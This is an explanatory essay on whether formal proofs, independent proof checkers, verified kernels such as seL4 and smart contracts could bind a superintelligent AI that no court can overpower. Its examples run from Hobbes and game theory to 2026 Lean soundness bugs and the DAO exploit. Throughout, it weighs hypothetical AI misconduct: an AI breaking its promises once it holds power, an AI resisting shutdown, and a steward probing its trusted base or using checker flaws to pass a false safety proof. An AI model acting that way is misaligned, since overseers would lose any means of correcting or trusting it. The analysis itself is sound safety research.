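# Whether proofs and cryptography could bind a superintelligence that nobody can overpower

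## Rights without anyone able to enforce them

A superintelligent steward is a hypothetical AI system, far more capable than all humans together, that runs or protects a civilisation and has promised to respect certain stated rights. It might promise, for example, that it will kill nobody, that people will keep their property, and that elections will continue and their results will count. One way to make such a promise safe would be to build a system whose goals include keeping it. Some researchers propose the narrower approach of building in compliance through program code that carries a mathematical proof of good behaviour, through cryptography, or through a design that requires the system to prove an action is allowed before taking it.

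The proposal responds to the problem that rights ordinarily depend on enforcement power, the ability of some other party to stop a breach or impose consequences for it. A tenant's right against eviction holds because a court will hear the tenant, bailiffs will carry out the ruling, and the landlord knows both. This power seldom has to be used, since the expectation of it is usually enough. But no court could enforce a ruling against a steward that can overpower everyone. The steward might still honour the right, but only by choice, and it could later choose differently.

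### Parchment, and the power to release

Constitution-writers have faced a milder form of this problem. In *Federalist 48*, written in February 1788 to support the proposed constitution of the United States, James Madison asked whether it was enough to mark the limits of the legislature, the executive and the courts precisely in the text and trust "these parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power". He noted that most American constitutions of his day had relied mainly on such barriers, but concluded that a "mere demarkation on parchment" was "not a sufficient guard" (quoted in Last Best Hope of Earth's *Constitution Sunday*, 2023). Other forces had to keep the institutions apart in practice, as University of Louisville's *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances* summarises the argument. In the American design, those forces are largely the other branches. A legislature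 can refuse money to a president, and a court can refuse to convict. Madison could rely on these checks because the branches were roughly equal, but a steward has no equal branch to check it.

In "Of Civil Laws", a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a state's laws do not bind the sovereign, the person or assembly that makes them. Only the sovereign can make a law, and only another law can cancel one, so the sovereign can repeal any law it finds troublesome. Hobbes reasoned that somebody who can be free whenever he likes is free already. A promise to oneself fails for the same reason, "because he that can bind, can release".

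Setting a judge over the sovereign would not solve the enforcement problem, according to the Hobbesian argument described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*. If the judge's powers are limited, someone can accuse the judge of overstepping them, and a further judge has to settle that dispute, and so on without end. If the judge's powers are unlimited, the judge is the real sovereign. The same argument applies to a guardian strong enough to discipline a steward.

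Hobbes's argument fits the steward imperfectly. He was writing about legal obligation, which a sovereign can dissolve by issuing a new law. A steward could not remove a physical or mathematical obstacle that way, and the proposals for proofs and cryptography rely on this difference. But a steward might also be harder to restrain than Hobbes's sovereign. Hobbes took people to be similar enough in body and mind that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts his assumption, no one is invulnerable. His sovereign needs soldiers who obey and can lose them, while a steward might need nobody. The question is then whether an agent can bind itself in a way it cannot later undo, given that it may be much stronger by then.

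### Why a binding promise would be worth having

Economists and philosophers have written a good deal about strategic commitments, which are steps that remove or penalise one's own later options so that others can rely on a promise. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* uses the standard illustration, the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, which gives the other driver a strong reason to give way.

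Friendlier commitments support most of commercial life. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict*, as quoted in the online essay *Precommitments*, that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". A person no one could sue would struggle to borrow money, because a lender would have only that person's word. A steward too strong for any court to hold to account is in the same position, so others have little reason to rely on its promises.

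A simple two-step game shows the difficulty precisely. Humans first choose whether to grant an AI power. If they do, the AI chooses whether to honour the agreed rights or violate them.

| Humans | AI | Payoff to humans | Payoff to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold power | (no move) | 1 | 1 |
| Grant power | Honours the rights | 3 | 3 |
| Grant power | Violates the rights | 0 | 5 |

Once an AI holds power, it gets 3 for respecting human rights and 5 for violating them, so it violates them. Humans can foresee this. They expect 0 if they hand over power and 1 if they withhold it, so they withhold it. Both sides end up with 1, although each could have had 3. A spoken promise does not help, because the AI still gets 5 for breaking it.

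Suppose the AI can remove its own option to violate before the humans decide. Granting power is then worth 3 to the humans, so they grant it. By giving up its best payoff, the AI gets 3 instead of 1, so it would accept any loss smaller than 2 units to be able to do this. A penalty above 2 for violating would also work, because it would bring the AI's payoff from violating below 3.

Humans do not strictly need certainty either. If they believe that the AI will honour the rights with probability *q*, granting power is worth 3*q* to them on average, which is more than 1 when *q* is above one third. This threshold is low only because the worst outcome in the table is 0. If that outcome were −97, to represent a disaster from which nobody recovers, *q* would have to exceed 98 per cent. Ordinary evidence of good character rarely supports that much confidence, which is a large part of why people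 want proofs.

The 5 in the table is also open to doubt, because it assumes that the AI would prefer to break its word. *Precommitments* discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit with the same structure. A traveller is dying of thirst in a desert, and a driver who can always tell when someone is lying offers him a lift into the city in exchange for $1,000 on arrival. The driver will take a traveller who keeps promises, but will leave behind one who recalculates his interest at every moment, because that traveller will see no reason to pay once he is safe. One reader of the essay objected that no act of binding is necessary, since anybody who values honesty at more than $1,000 will pay. Likewise, a steward that cared enough about people's rights would not rate violation at 5, and the humans would be safe without any mechanism.

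Even if an AI had good values, humans would still have to know that it did. The driver in the story can detect lies with supernatural skill, but humans can't do that with an AI. *Precommitments* uses the philosopher David Gauthier's word "translucent" to describe how people usually are, meaning that others can judge their disposition to cooperate with more than guesswork but less than certainty. Software is in principle easier to inspect than a brain, and game theorists have studied the extreme case, in which programs read each other's source code before they act. Good values and binding mechanisms are alternative ways to reach the same box in the table, and humans would have to verify whichever one they relied on before handing over power.

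The timing matters a great deal. While humans can still withhold, the AI has 2 units to gain from a credible promise and so a reason to help make one. After the transfer, the top row of the table no longer applies. The AI chooses between 3 and 5, and a new commitment could only lower its payoff. An earlier commitment may still stand, but only if the AI cannot release itself, which is Hobbes's point again. *Precommitments* opens with the story of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The rope held partly because he was no stronger near the island than he had been the day before. A steward that kept improving would test its constraints with abilities that nobody had when the constraints were chosen.

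### Promises while power is shifting

The simple game has a single moment of transfer, but in practice the balance of power would probably shift over months or years. Theorists of war have studied how such shifts affect promises. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies their theory to AI systems with roughly human abilities whose goals conflict with ours. He starts from a standard model in which two sides contest a pot of resources. War destroys a fraction *d* of the pot, and the AI side wins the rest with probability *p*. Fighting is therefore worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AI and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humans. If the sides are evenly matched and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each expects 0.4 of the pot from fighting, while an even split gives each 0.5. As long as both sides agree on the odds and keep their word, some peaceful division always gives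 each more than it expects from war.

The second condition fails if the odds change. If the AI's chance of winning in the example later rises to 0.9, fighting becomes worth 0.72 to the AI and 0.08 to humans. An AI that had agreed to take half the pot would then do better by breaking the agreement, and humans could have predicted this when the agreement was made. Goldstein calls this a commitment problem, meaning that both sides would prefer some bargain to war but neither can trust the other to keep it. The side whose odds are falling is then tempted to attack while its chances are good, and the other side, expecting this, is tempted to attack first. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect the odds to shift in the AI's favour: steady gains from more data and computing power, abilities that appear suddenly as models grow, and AI systems that improve AI systems.

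He also reports a finding by the political scientist James Fearon that suggests a way out. When power shifts continuously, rational parties may still be able to avoid war by bargaining, and sudden jumps are the most dangerous. Humans could therefore hand over authority in instalments, each conditional on good conduct with the last, so that an AI that values the coming instalments has a reason to behave. This policy is sensible, and humans would learn a good deal along the way. But it relies on humans being able to refuse the next instalment. At the step that takes the AI beyond anyone's control, they lose that ability, and the payoffs of 3 and 5 from the earlier game apply unchanged.

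Some agreements are harder still because the parties are bargaining over power itself. Goldstein's examples are an AI's right to improve itself and a human right to switch it off. Allowing limited self-improvement shifts some power to the AI, and accepting an off-switch makes the AI weaker. Agreeing to any device that really bound a steward would also be a bargain over power. There is therefore some tension in the idea that an AI would volunteer for one, since it would do so only while it expected to gain more from human trust than it lost in freedom of action.

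Goldstein restricts his analysis to AIs of broadly human power. Bargaining models don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills, he reasons, because the stronger side loses less and less from conflict as the gap in power widens. His theory therefore applies only until about the point when a steward arrives.

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that law could do part of the binding in the meantime. In their model, present law leaves humans and capable AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. A company that owns an AI with the wrong goals will want to shut it down or reprogram it, the AI will want to prevent that, and each side does best by disabling the other first, whatever the other does. Threats of legal punishment hardly help, since an AI that already expects to be switched off has nothing to lose. Human promises are also weak, because people cannot assure an AI that they will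 keep honouring its entitlements as its abilities grow. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Many small trades would then make peace more valuable to both sides than victory, and courts could punish AIs by taking their wealth.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge a limit to this. Humans and AIs could not simply sign a contract not to destroy one another, because after a breach "there would be no one left in the aftermath to sue". Ordinary contracts work because a court has more power than the parties. Salib and Goldstein think trade could stay worthwhile for longer than many people expect, even with AIs that outdo humans at everything, since such AIs might still gain by leaving lesser tasks to us. That may be right, and it would lower the 5 in the table, but there would still be no court to enforce an agreement. If a steward were in place, it would decide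 whether to trade with people or take what they have.

### What a formal proof is

If no court can overpower the steward, perhaps mathematics can bind it. A simple program that manages a bank account shows how a proof could help. The owner wants the balance never to fall below zero. Testing a million withdrawals shows only whether the program handles those correctly, while a proof covers every possible withdrawal. The proof might go as follows. The balance starts at zero or above, and only two routines change it. The deposit routine adds a positive amount, so it cannot push the balance below zero. The withdrawal routine stops if the request exceeds the balance, so it cannot either. Since every step keeps the balance at zero or above, no sequence of steps, however long or cleverly chosen, can make it negative.

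A formal proof breaks such an argument into small steps, each of which follows by a fixed rule from the axioms or from earlier steps. The statement it proves, here that the balance is always at least zero, is the specification, a formal statement of what a system must or must not do. A proof checker is a program that checks the steps and accepts or rejects the proof. Its kernel is the core part that applies the rules and makes the final decision. A checker is sound if it accepts no proof of a false statement.

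Proofs appeal to people worried about a superintelligence because checking a proof takes only patience and a fairly small program, even though finding it may take more ingenuity than any human has. The checker does not need to trust the proof's author or follow what the author had in mind. In this picture, people who could not audit a steward's reasoning could still demand a proof from it and check it themselves.

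What they learned would depend on assumptions that no one had proved. The kernel must be sound, the compiler must have translated the program faithfully into machine instructions, and the processor must carry out those instructions as its manual describes. No stray fault may flip a bit in memory, and nobody may alter the stored balance by a route that bypasses both routines. Everything that must work, unproved, for the guarantee to hold is called the trusted base. "Trusted" is slightly misleading, because these are the parts whose failure could harm the owner, and an engineer wants as few of them as possible. A short list is usually good enough against ordinary faults and thieves, but a steward with a motive to escape could search each item on it for weaknesses.

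The specification can also be the wrong one. If it requires only that an account's balance never fall below zero, a program that pays the whole balance to a stranger satisfies it, and the proof that it does is valid.

### Preventing a breach and revealing one

Any check shifts trust without entirely removing it. The remaining trust is partly in the mechanism and partly in the surroundings that give the mechanism its meaning. For example, a haulage firm might fit a lorry with a speed governor, which holds the engine back above a set speed, so that the driver will keep to the limit. An inspector can take the governor apart and become very confident that it works, which is trust in the mechanism. But the promise was that the driver would keep to the limit, and he may borrow another lorry, or the firm may have set the governor for motorways when the route runs past schools. Inspecting the governor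 can't settle whether either has happened. Trust in the surroundings comes from acquaintance with the people and institutions involved and from general knowledge of how things go, and it is seldom as firm as trust in a well-tested device.

Proofs are unusually good at strengthening trust in a mechanism. In the account example, they could make it very likely that the two routines do what the specification requires. They do little to establish facts outside the program, such as whether the number in the computer corresponds to money that a bank will pay out. Much of the difficulty in securing the rights that people would want from a steward lies outside the program too, since "property", "election" and "harm" have no exact meaning anywhere, unlike "balance", which the program defines.

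Many lorries also carry a tachograph, which records speeds and driving hours. It can't stop a driver from speeding, as the governor does, but it shows afterwards that he did. Much of cryptography likewise detects violations rather than preventing them. One example is the cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes a piece of data now so that nobody can later swap it unnoticed. (It does not bind conduct, as a strategic commitment does.) Such records can be extremely hard to falsify, and they do a great deal of good among parties of comparable strength, because people behave differently when they expect to be caught and fined.

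In the game, detection deters the AI only if someone can penalise it. Suppose a breach is discovered with probability *r* and the penalty on discovery is *F*. Violating the rights is then worth 5 − *rF* to the AI and honouring them is worth 3, so the AI honours them only if *rF* is greater than 2. With perfect detection (*r* = 1), humans would know for certain that the AI had violated their rights, but if nobody can impose a penalty, *F* is 0 and the AI still prefers 5 to 3.

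Detecting a breach is useful only while someone can act on it. Before humans transfer power to an AI, they can respond to a breach by withholding that power, which is a sufficient penalty. Several AI systems of similar strength might punish one another's breaches, if they cared to. Against a steward with no rivals, only prevention could work, and it would have to work every time against the most capable opponent that has ever existed, with nobody able to step in if it failed.

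Actual systems mix the two, and their makers often describe them in terms that blur the difference. Four questions help to take a particular case apart:

- What exactly is guaranteed? The answer is the specification as someone wrote it down, which may be a good deal narrower than the right that people had in mind.
- What makes a breach impossible or costly? It might be a mathematical fact, a property of some hardware, a sum of money at stake, or a person with the authority to intervene.
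- Who acts on a breach once it comes to light, and would they still be able to act if the party in breach were stronger than they are?
- Who can change the mechanism? An owner with a password, a majority of users or an agent that rewrites its own code may each hold the power to release that Hobbes described.

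## Verified software and the programs that check its proofs

A well-known method of using proofs to make software follow rules grew out of a common problem, which is that operating systems have to run programs written by strangers. An operating system's kernel is the core that controls the machine's memory and devices. (A proof checker's kernel is a different thing, though in both cases everything else depends on it.) Some applications would run much faster if they could place some of their own code inside the operating system's kernel, but a fault there can crash the whole machine. Designers can have the system check each step of this code as it runs, which is slow, or accept only code that carries a trusted person's digital signature. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the computer scientist George Necula objected that signatures depend on personal authority, and that even trusted people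 make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously.

His alternative was proof-carrying code. The recipient first publishes a safety policy, a formal statement of what foreign code may do. The producer writes the code, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends the code with the proof. The recipient then runs a small proof checker, which either rejects the package or lets the code load. After that, the code can run any number of times at full speed with no further checks, because the proof covers every possible run.

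### A packet filter with a proof attached

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tried the method on packet filters. A packet filter is a short routine that checks whether each packet of data arriving from a network should go to a particular application. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. The filter could jump only forwards, which guaranteed that it would finish, and it could not change certain registers (the processor's storage slots).

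The policy also includes a precondition, which is what the operating system guarantees whenever it calls the filter. Register r1 will hold the packet's address and r2 its length in bytes. If rd(*a*) means "it is safe to read the eight-byte word at address *a*", the relevant part of the precondition is this:

- r2 ≥ 64, since no Ethernet packet is shorter than 64 bytes.
- rd(r1 + *i*) for every *i* that is a multiple of 8, with 0 ≤ *i* < r2.

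A simplified filter that accepts only Internet traffic could have four steps:

1. Load the word at address r1 + 8.
2. Pick out the two bytes that give the packet's type.
3. Put 1 in the result register if they match the code for Internet traffic, and 0 if they don't.
4. Return.

The recipient's software goes through these steps backwards and collects the conditions that must be true for each one to be safe. Returning requires nothing, and neither do steps 3 and 2, which only move values between registers. Step 1 reads memory, so it requires rd(r1 + 8). The proof must therefore show that the precondition implies rd(r1 + 8), whatever the registers and memory contain. Since 8 is a nonnegative multiple of 8 and is less than 64, which is at most r2, putting *i* = 8 into the precondition gives rd(r1 + 8).

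Suppose the producer had written r1 + 200 instead. The proof would then need 200 < r2, but the precondition guarantees only that r2 is at least 64. No proof exists, because a packet of 100 bytes would make the filter read outside its memory. The producer can repair the filter by making it compare 200 with r2 first and skip the load if the packet is too short. The statement to prove then becomes "if 200 < r2, then rd(r1 + 200)", which follows directly from the precondition.

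The recipient computes the statement to be proved from the code it receives, so a dishonest producer cannot substitute an easier one. If somebody alters the code on the way, the statement will probably change and the proof will no longer fit it. If an altered package still passes the check, its code obeys the policy, which is all the recipient asked for.

Necula and Lee wrote four filters of 8 to 47 instructions. Their software usually found the proofs in 5 to 10 seconds, and checking a proof took about 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. The filters then needed no checks while they ran. The standard method, which used such checks, was about ten times slower. After 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on the network they measured, one filter had saved as much time as its proof had taken to check. The proof checker was about five pages of C, and Necula and Lee pointed out that programmers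 who distrusted it could easily write their own, an idea that became very important thirty years later.

This division of labour suits a weak recipient facing a strong producer, but the recipient must still trust the checker, the policy and the processor, and the operating system must satisfy the precondition. Necula and Lee's policy also omitted a good deal, including any requirement that a filter's answers be correct, so a filter that rejected every packet would have passed. A rejected package stays out only because the operating system controls what the processor runs. This gives the recipient a small amount of enforcement power, which lasts only as long as the producer has no other way onto the machine. Researchers have since proposed extending proof-carrying code to AI systems, where keeping that control would be much harder.

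### A whole kernel

A 47-instruction filter is far smaller than any software that could run a civilisation. The best-known demonstration that a complete, useful system can be proved correct is seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating-system kernel stripped down to the essentials. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed was the first proof of functional correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel. Functional correctness means that the program always does what its specification describes, a much stronger property than the memory safety that Necula and Lee proved for their filters.

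The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The top layer is an abstract specification, which describes the effect of every request a program can make. The middle layer is an executable specification, which the team generated from a prototype and which contains the data structures and algorithms. The bottom layer is 8,700 lines of C. The team proved that each layer refines the one above, so any property they prove of the abstract specification also holds for the C code, provided it has the form their logic handles. They wrote the proof by hand in Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people build formal proofs and checks them. Around 80 per cent of the properties they proved had the same form as the bank-account argument.

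The results rule out whole classes of error. The seL4 project lists buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory), memory leaks and arithmetic exceptions among the faults that cannot occur, though it adds that not every property holds on every processor type and configuration. Attackers find such faults in ordinary software year after year.

*seL4 and capability kernels*, an unsigned reference page, puts the seL4 proof at about 400,000 lines and the work at about 21 person-years. Such totals depend on the version and on what one counts, but even 200,000 lines would be more than twenty lines of proof for each line of C. The team designed the kernel to make the proof easier. It ran on a single processor, with interrupts mostly switched off, because proofs about things happening at the same time are much harder. Programs outside the kernel decided how to allocate memory, so that,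 as Klein and colleagues explain, the team had to prove only that the allocation mechanism worked, not that any policy for using it made sense.

The seL4 project is unusually open about what remains unproved. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the trusted base, and the main items show how many kinds of assumptions a proof about code can rest on.

| Outside the proof | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Hand-written assembly | About 340 lines on ARM processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel |
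| Boot code | About 1,200 lines that load the kernel and set up its first state |
| Hardware | Must match the formal model, run within its operating conditions and be free of tampering |
| Devices with direct memory access | Could overwrite the kernel, so their drivers need proofs of their own |
| Timing | Secrets might leak through how long operations take |

In 2009 the list would also have included the compiler. The project team has since removed it for some processors by using automatic tools to prove that the machine code matches the C code. With enough work, engineers can shorten a trusted base this way, and the team thinks they could in principle remove most of the items about code. The team accepts that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain.

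Timing leaks have been among the harder problems. Two programs that are forbidden to communicate can still share parts of a processor, and one may learn something about the other from small delays. The existing proof that secrets do not leak covers the kernel's storage but not timing. Sison (2026) says in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the effort to prove the absence of timing leaks depends entirely on a new contract between hardware and software, which requires chips to guarantee certain behaviour. Sison also describes a long-standing gap between the formal account of the kernel's behaviour and an account that a verified program running on it could use.

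seL4 is encouraging for the steward problem in one respect, because the kernel confines the programs that run on it and its proof holds however intelligent those programs are. Even a program far more intelligent than the kernel's developers would find no buffer overflow to exploit. It would have to escape through something the formal model omits, such as a device, a timing effect, a flaw in the chip, or a person with permission to install a different kernel. A steward that ran factories and employed people would have many such routes.

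### Where bugs in verified systems turn up

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems whose developers had proved them correct, and found 16 bugs. A distributed system is a group of computers that keep shared data consistent by exchanging messages. Some of the bugs could crash a server or make it return wrong results. Most were in the thin layer of ordinary code that connected the verified program to the operating system and the network, and others were in the specifications and in the tools that checked the proofs. The proofs relied on these parts being correct. The study found no mistakes in the verified protocols, although such mistakes are common in systems without proofs.

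A similar dispute arose in February 2026. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reported five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries that CE Labs had partly verified. According to Symbolic Software, CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. This account deserves some caution because Symbolic Software is a party to the dispute, but both claims could well be true. A customer who installs a "verified" library also runs the parts without proofs, which an attacker will try first.

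AI has made verified software much cheaper to write, and also cheaper to attack. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, noted that parallel AI agents had written a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, and complained that nobody was formally verifying software produced this way. Leonardo de Moura is the chief architect of Lean, a programming language in which people can also write and check formal proofs. His favoured example of a better way was lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote in Lean. They proved, among other things, that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the exact original.

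Kiran Gopinathan, a researcher in formal verification, tested that claim that spring and described the test in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published in To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!. He removed the theorems and documentation so that an attacker would not learn that the code "had no bugs" and give up, then had a Claude agent search the remaining code for bugs. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, feeding the program huge numbers of mutated inputs and watching for crashes. It ran sixteen fuzzers for about 19 hours, executing the program more than 105 million times. It also wrote 48 hostile files by hand, modelled on old flaws in similar software.

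The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. The flaw affected every version of Lean released up to then. The agent also found that a malformed archive could crash lean-zip itself, because the unverified code that reads archive files lacked a check. Gopinathan compared these results with an earlier finding about CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. In 2011, researchers who tested CompCert heavily found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages.

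His result is good evidence that verification works well where people apply it, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the proofs. Lean's language rules prevent many memory errors even in programs that nobody has proved anything about, and fuzzing is better at finding crashes than wrong answers. The runtime bug is more worrying than the crash because every compiled Lean program depends on the runtime, however thorough its own proofs are. The missing check that caused the crash affects only one program, and a proof about the archive reader would probably have exposed it.

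### False theorems that passed

All these bugs were outside the proofs themselves. In 2026 people also found flaws in the programs that check proofs, which do more damage. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a checker that accepts one proof of a falsehood can be made to accept a proof of anything, including a proof that a program obeys its safety policy.

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin, working with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, reported seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq, a long-established proof assistant called Coq until 2025. He reported none in Lean's official kernel. De Moura responded that the defence against such flaws is to require every proof to pass several checkers, each written independently by different people. Slides that Lean (2026) published in June list the official kernel, written in C++, and three alternatives: nanoda and nanobruijn, both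 written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. Anyone can build another kernel and submit it to a public site. If one kernel accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a bug.

Lean had a clean record in March, but on 22 July its developers issued a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious "meta program", meaning a program that constructs proofs and hands them to the kernel, could make the kernel accept any statement as a theorem. The bug was less alarming than it sounds because the malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in cruder ways. For proofs from sources that might be dishonest, Lean's developers recommend a separate tool called comparator, which the bug did not affect.

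Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Mathematicians have tried to settle it for nearly a century. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted Kumar's disproof, but it was invalid because it exploited a bug.

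De Moura describes two unrelated flaws in his account of the episode, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post on the discussion site Tildes. The official kernel skipped a check on part of certain data-type definitions. Nanoda made that check but omitted a different one, and the old version wrongly accepted the part of Kumar's proof that the official kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda flaw, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both flaws came to light around the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

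On 28 July Gopinathan, who wrote the lean-zip test, reduced Kumar's long proof to a short proof of a plainly false statement and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. In a release note that day, they acknowledged that this bug worked even against users of comparator, and urged anyone checking possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

On 10 August Lean's developers listed further repairs. Including the two from July, the list contains five soundness bugs in the kernel or the module system, one possible soundness bug, and several changes that only make the kernel stricter. Two of the five affected people who used comparator without an external checker. Several of the repairs, like the one for the Collatz bug, concern the rules by which users define new data types. Those rules make Lean convenient for mathematicians, but they also make its kernel more complicated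 than the five pages of C that were enough for packet filters.

In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the security company Trail of Bits, presented a very short, invalid proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Lean lets authors shorten a proof by running compiled code and accepting its answer, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. The flaw this time was in a text-handling routine, not the kernel, and the routine gave different results in the compiled code and in Lean's logic. Lean lists the use of this shortcut as an extra axiom, so a careful reader could have spotted it. The developers merged a fix for the memory-safety side of the problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days after the report.

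### How much independent checkers can do

These months can be read as reassuring. People found the flaws, published them, and mostly repaired them within hours or days. The Collatz proof passed only because of separate bugs in two programs, and the current version of nanoda would have rejected it. De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, provided that users keep both kernels up to date. AI models are also helping defenders search their own checkers for flaws before somebody malicious does, and a kernel is small enough that this could plausibly remove most of its flaws.

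These bugs also don't cast much doubt on seL4 or on honest mathematics. The seL4 project assumes that its prover checked "this particular proof" correctly, and advises anyone who is worried to worry about hardware and boot code instead. That advice is sensible when the people writing a proof want a true theorem, because a flaw in the prover would mislead them only if their proof was wrong, they hit the flaw by accident, and they failed to notice. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, commented on the Collatz case in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* He noted that people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and that a "new and monstrous bug" could appear tomorrow.

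A steward might look for a way to prove a false theorem. Suppose that humans check its proofs with three kernels, and that each has a one-in-ten chance of containing a flaw that a given attacker could find and use. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three kernels are vulnerable is one in a thousand. The attacker would also have to combine three exploits in a single proof, so the three kernels together give excellent protection against most attackers.

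But the one-in-ten figure depends on the attacker as well as the kernel. If a far more capable attacker has a nine-in-ten chance against each kernel, the chance that all three are vulnerable rises to about 73 per cent. The kernels also aren't fully independent. Lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because that part of its code was ported from the official kernel. Developers who work separately from the same description of the logic may also misread it in the same place. Kumar's proof already contained a combined exploit for two kernels, though one of them was out of date.

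The events of 2026 also show that a failed search for bugs is weak evidence that none exist. In March a skilled researcher working with Claude Opus 4.6 broke Rocq seven times and found nothing in Lean's official kernel, but by August Lean's developers had fixed several soundness bugs in that kernel. The March result was much better evidence of what the model could find with that amount of effort than of what the kernel contained. For the same reason, if humans searched their checkers with the best models available to them, and the steward was better than all of those models, they could not tell whether they had removed the last flaw.

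One can prove that a checker is sound, and a good proof would make a hidden flaw much less likely. But another checker would have to check that proof, and it would run on a processor that nobody has proved correct in every respect. A simpler logic would help more directly, because a kernel of a few pages leaves less room for mistakes and more people can write their own version of it. However, proofs become longer and some properties become harder to state. That tradeoff is worthwhile for a narrow promise about memory, but it is much less clear that anyone could state a promise about property or elections in such a logic at all.

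Quick repairs are also less reassuring against a steward than in ordinary use. Kumar published his false theorem, and it concerned a famous open problem, so experts had good reason to examine it closely. A false proof that new software obeys its safety policy would look like a routine success, and its author would keep quiet about the flaw. Humans could keep every proof they had accepted and recheck them all whenever somebody fixed a kernel, which would take little effort and be well worth doing. A recheck might reveal that a program had been running for a year on a false proof. They could remove an ordinary supplier's program the same afternoon, but if the program had already given a steward control of the machines, they would have found the bug too late to use the fix.

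## The DAO, a contract that was meant to enforce itself

Whoever controls a machine can remove or replace a verified program on it. A smart contract is meant to keep any single person from having that control. It is a program that holds digital money and pays it out by fixed rules, and it runs on thousands of computers with different owners, none of whom can alter it alone. *The Limits of Code Deference* (Hinkes, 2021) quotes the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who wrote in 1997 that contract terms built into software could "make breach of contract expensive (if desired, sometimes prohibitively so)".

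A smart contract could in theory supply the penalty that no court could impose on a steward. In the earlier game, any penalty above 2 was enough to make the AI honour people's rights. Suppose the AI locks a bond worth 3 in a smart contract before it receives power, and the contract will pay the bond to the victims after any violation. The AI then does better by honouring the rights.

### How a contract runs on many computers

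Ethereum, which launched in 2015, is the best-known network for smart contracts. Each computer in the network, called a node, keeps a copy of the same ledger. The ledger records how much ether (the network's currency) every account holds, and it stores the code of every contract. To use a contract, a person sends the network a signed transaction. In 2016 the network handled it like this:

1. Miners, who ran powerful computers for profit, gathered transactions into a block and raced to solve a puzzle that took a great deal of computation. The winner published the block and earned new ether.
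2. Every node ran the block's transactions for itself, with the same code and the same starting balances.
3. If a node got the same results as the miner, it added the block to its ledger. If the block contained a payment that no owner had signed or no contract's code had ordered, the node discarded it.
4. When two valid chains of blocks competed, nodes followed the one with more computation behind it.

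The third step makes cheating hard. If a miner credits himself with a million ether, every node discards his block and he has wasted his electricity. The check works only because the code is deterministic, meaning the same inputs give the same result on every machine. The author of a contract also cannot simply patch it later, because nodes will keep running the version in the ledger.

### A fund without managers

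The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", was an investment fund made of smart contracts. It opened on 30 April 2016 with no company, board or staff. Anyone could buy tokens with ether, and token holders would vote on which projects to finance. Within a month it had raised about $150 million and held nearly 14 per cent of all ether.

The DAO's promoters advertised that "code is law". Under its terms, which Hinkes reproduces, no document could add obligations to those in the code, and English explanations were "merely offered for educational purposes". This was an unusually pure strategic commitment, because investors didn't have to trust a manager who might later change his mind.

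An investor could leave by calling a function named "split", which moved the investor's share into a new "child" fund. In simplified form, the function looked up what the investor was owed, paid it, and then set the investor's record to zero. But on Ethereum, a payment to a contract can start that contract's own code before the payer reaches its next step. An attacker with 10 ether in the fund could exploit this order:

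1. The attacker's contract calls split. The fund finds 10 in the record and pays 10.
2. The payment starts the attacker's code, which calls split again. The fund has not yet cleared the record, so it finds 10 and pays 10 more.
3. After thirty payments the attacker's code stops calling, and the fund at last sets the record to zero. The attacker has 300 ether.

The proof about the bank account in the first section assumed that one routine finishes before another starts. In this example the recorded balance never falls below zero either, so a proof of that property would have been valid even while the money drained away. A useful specification would have required that no investor take out more than his share. The programmers could have met this requirement by clearing the record before paying.

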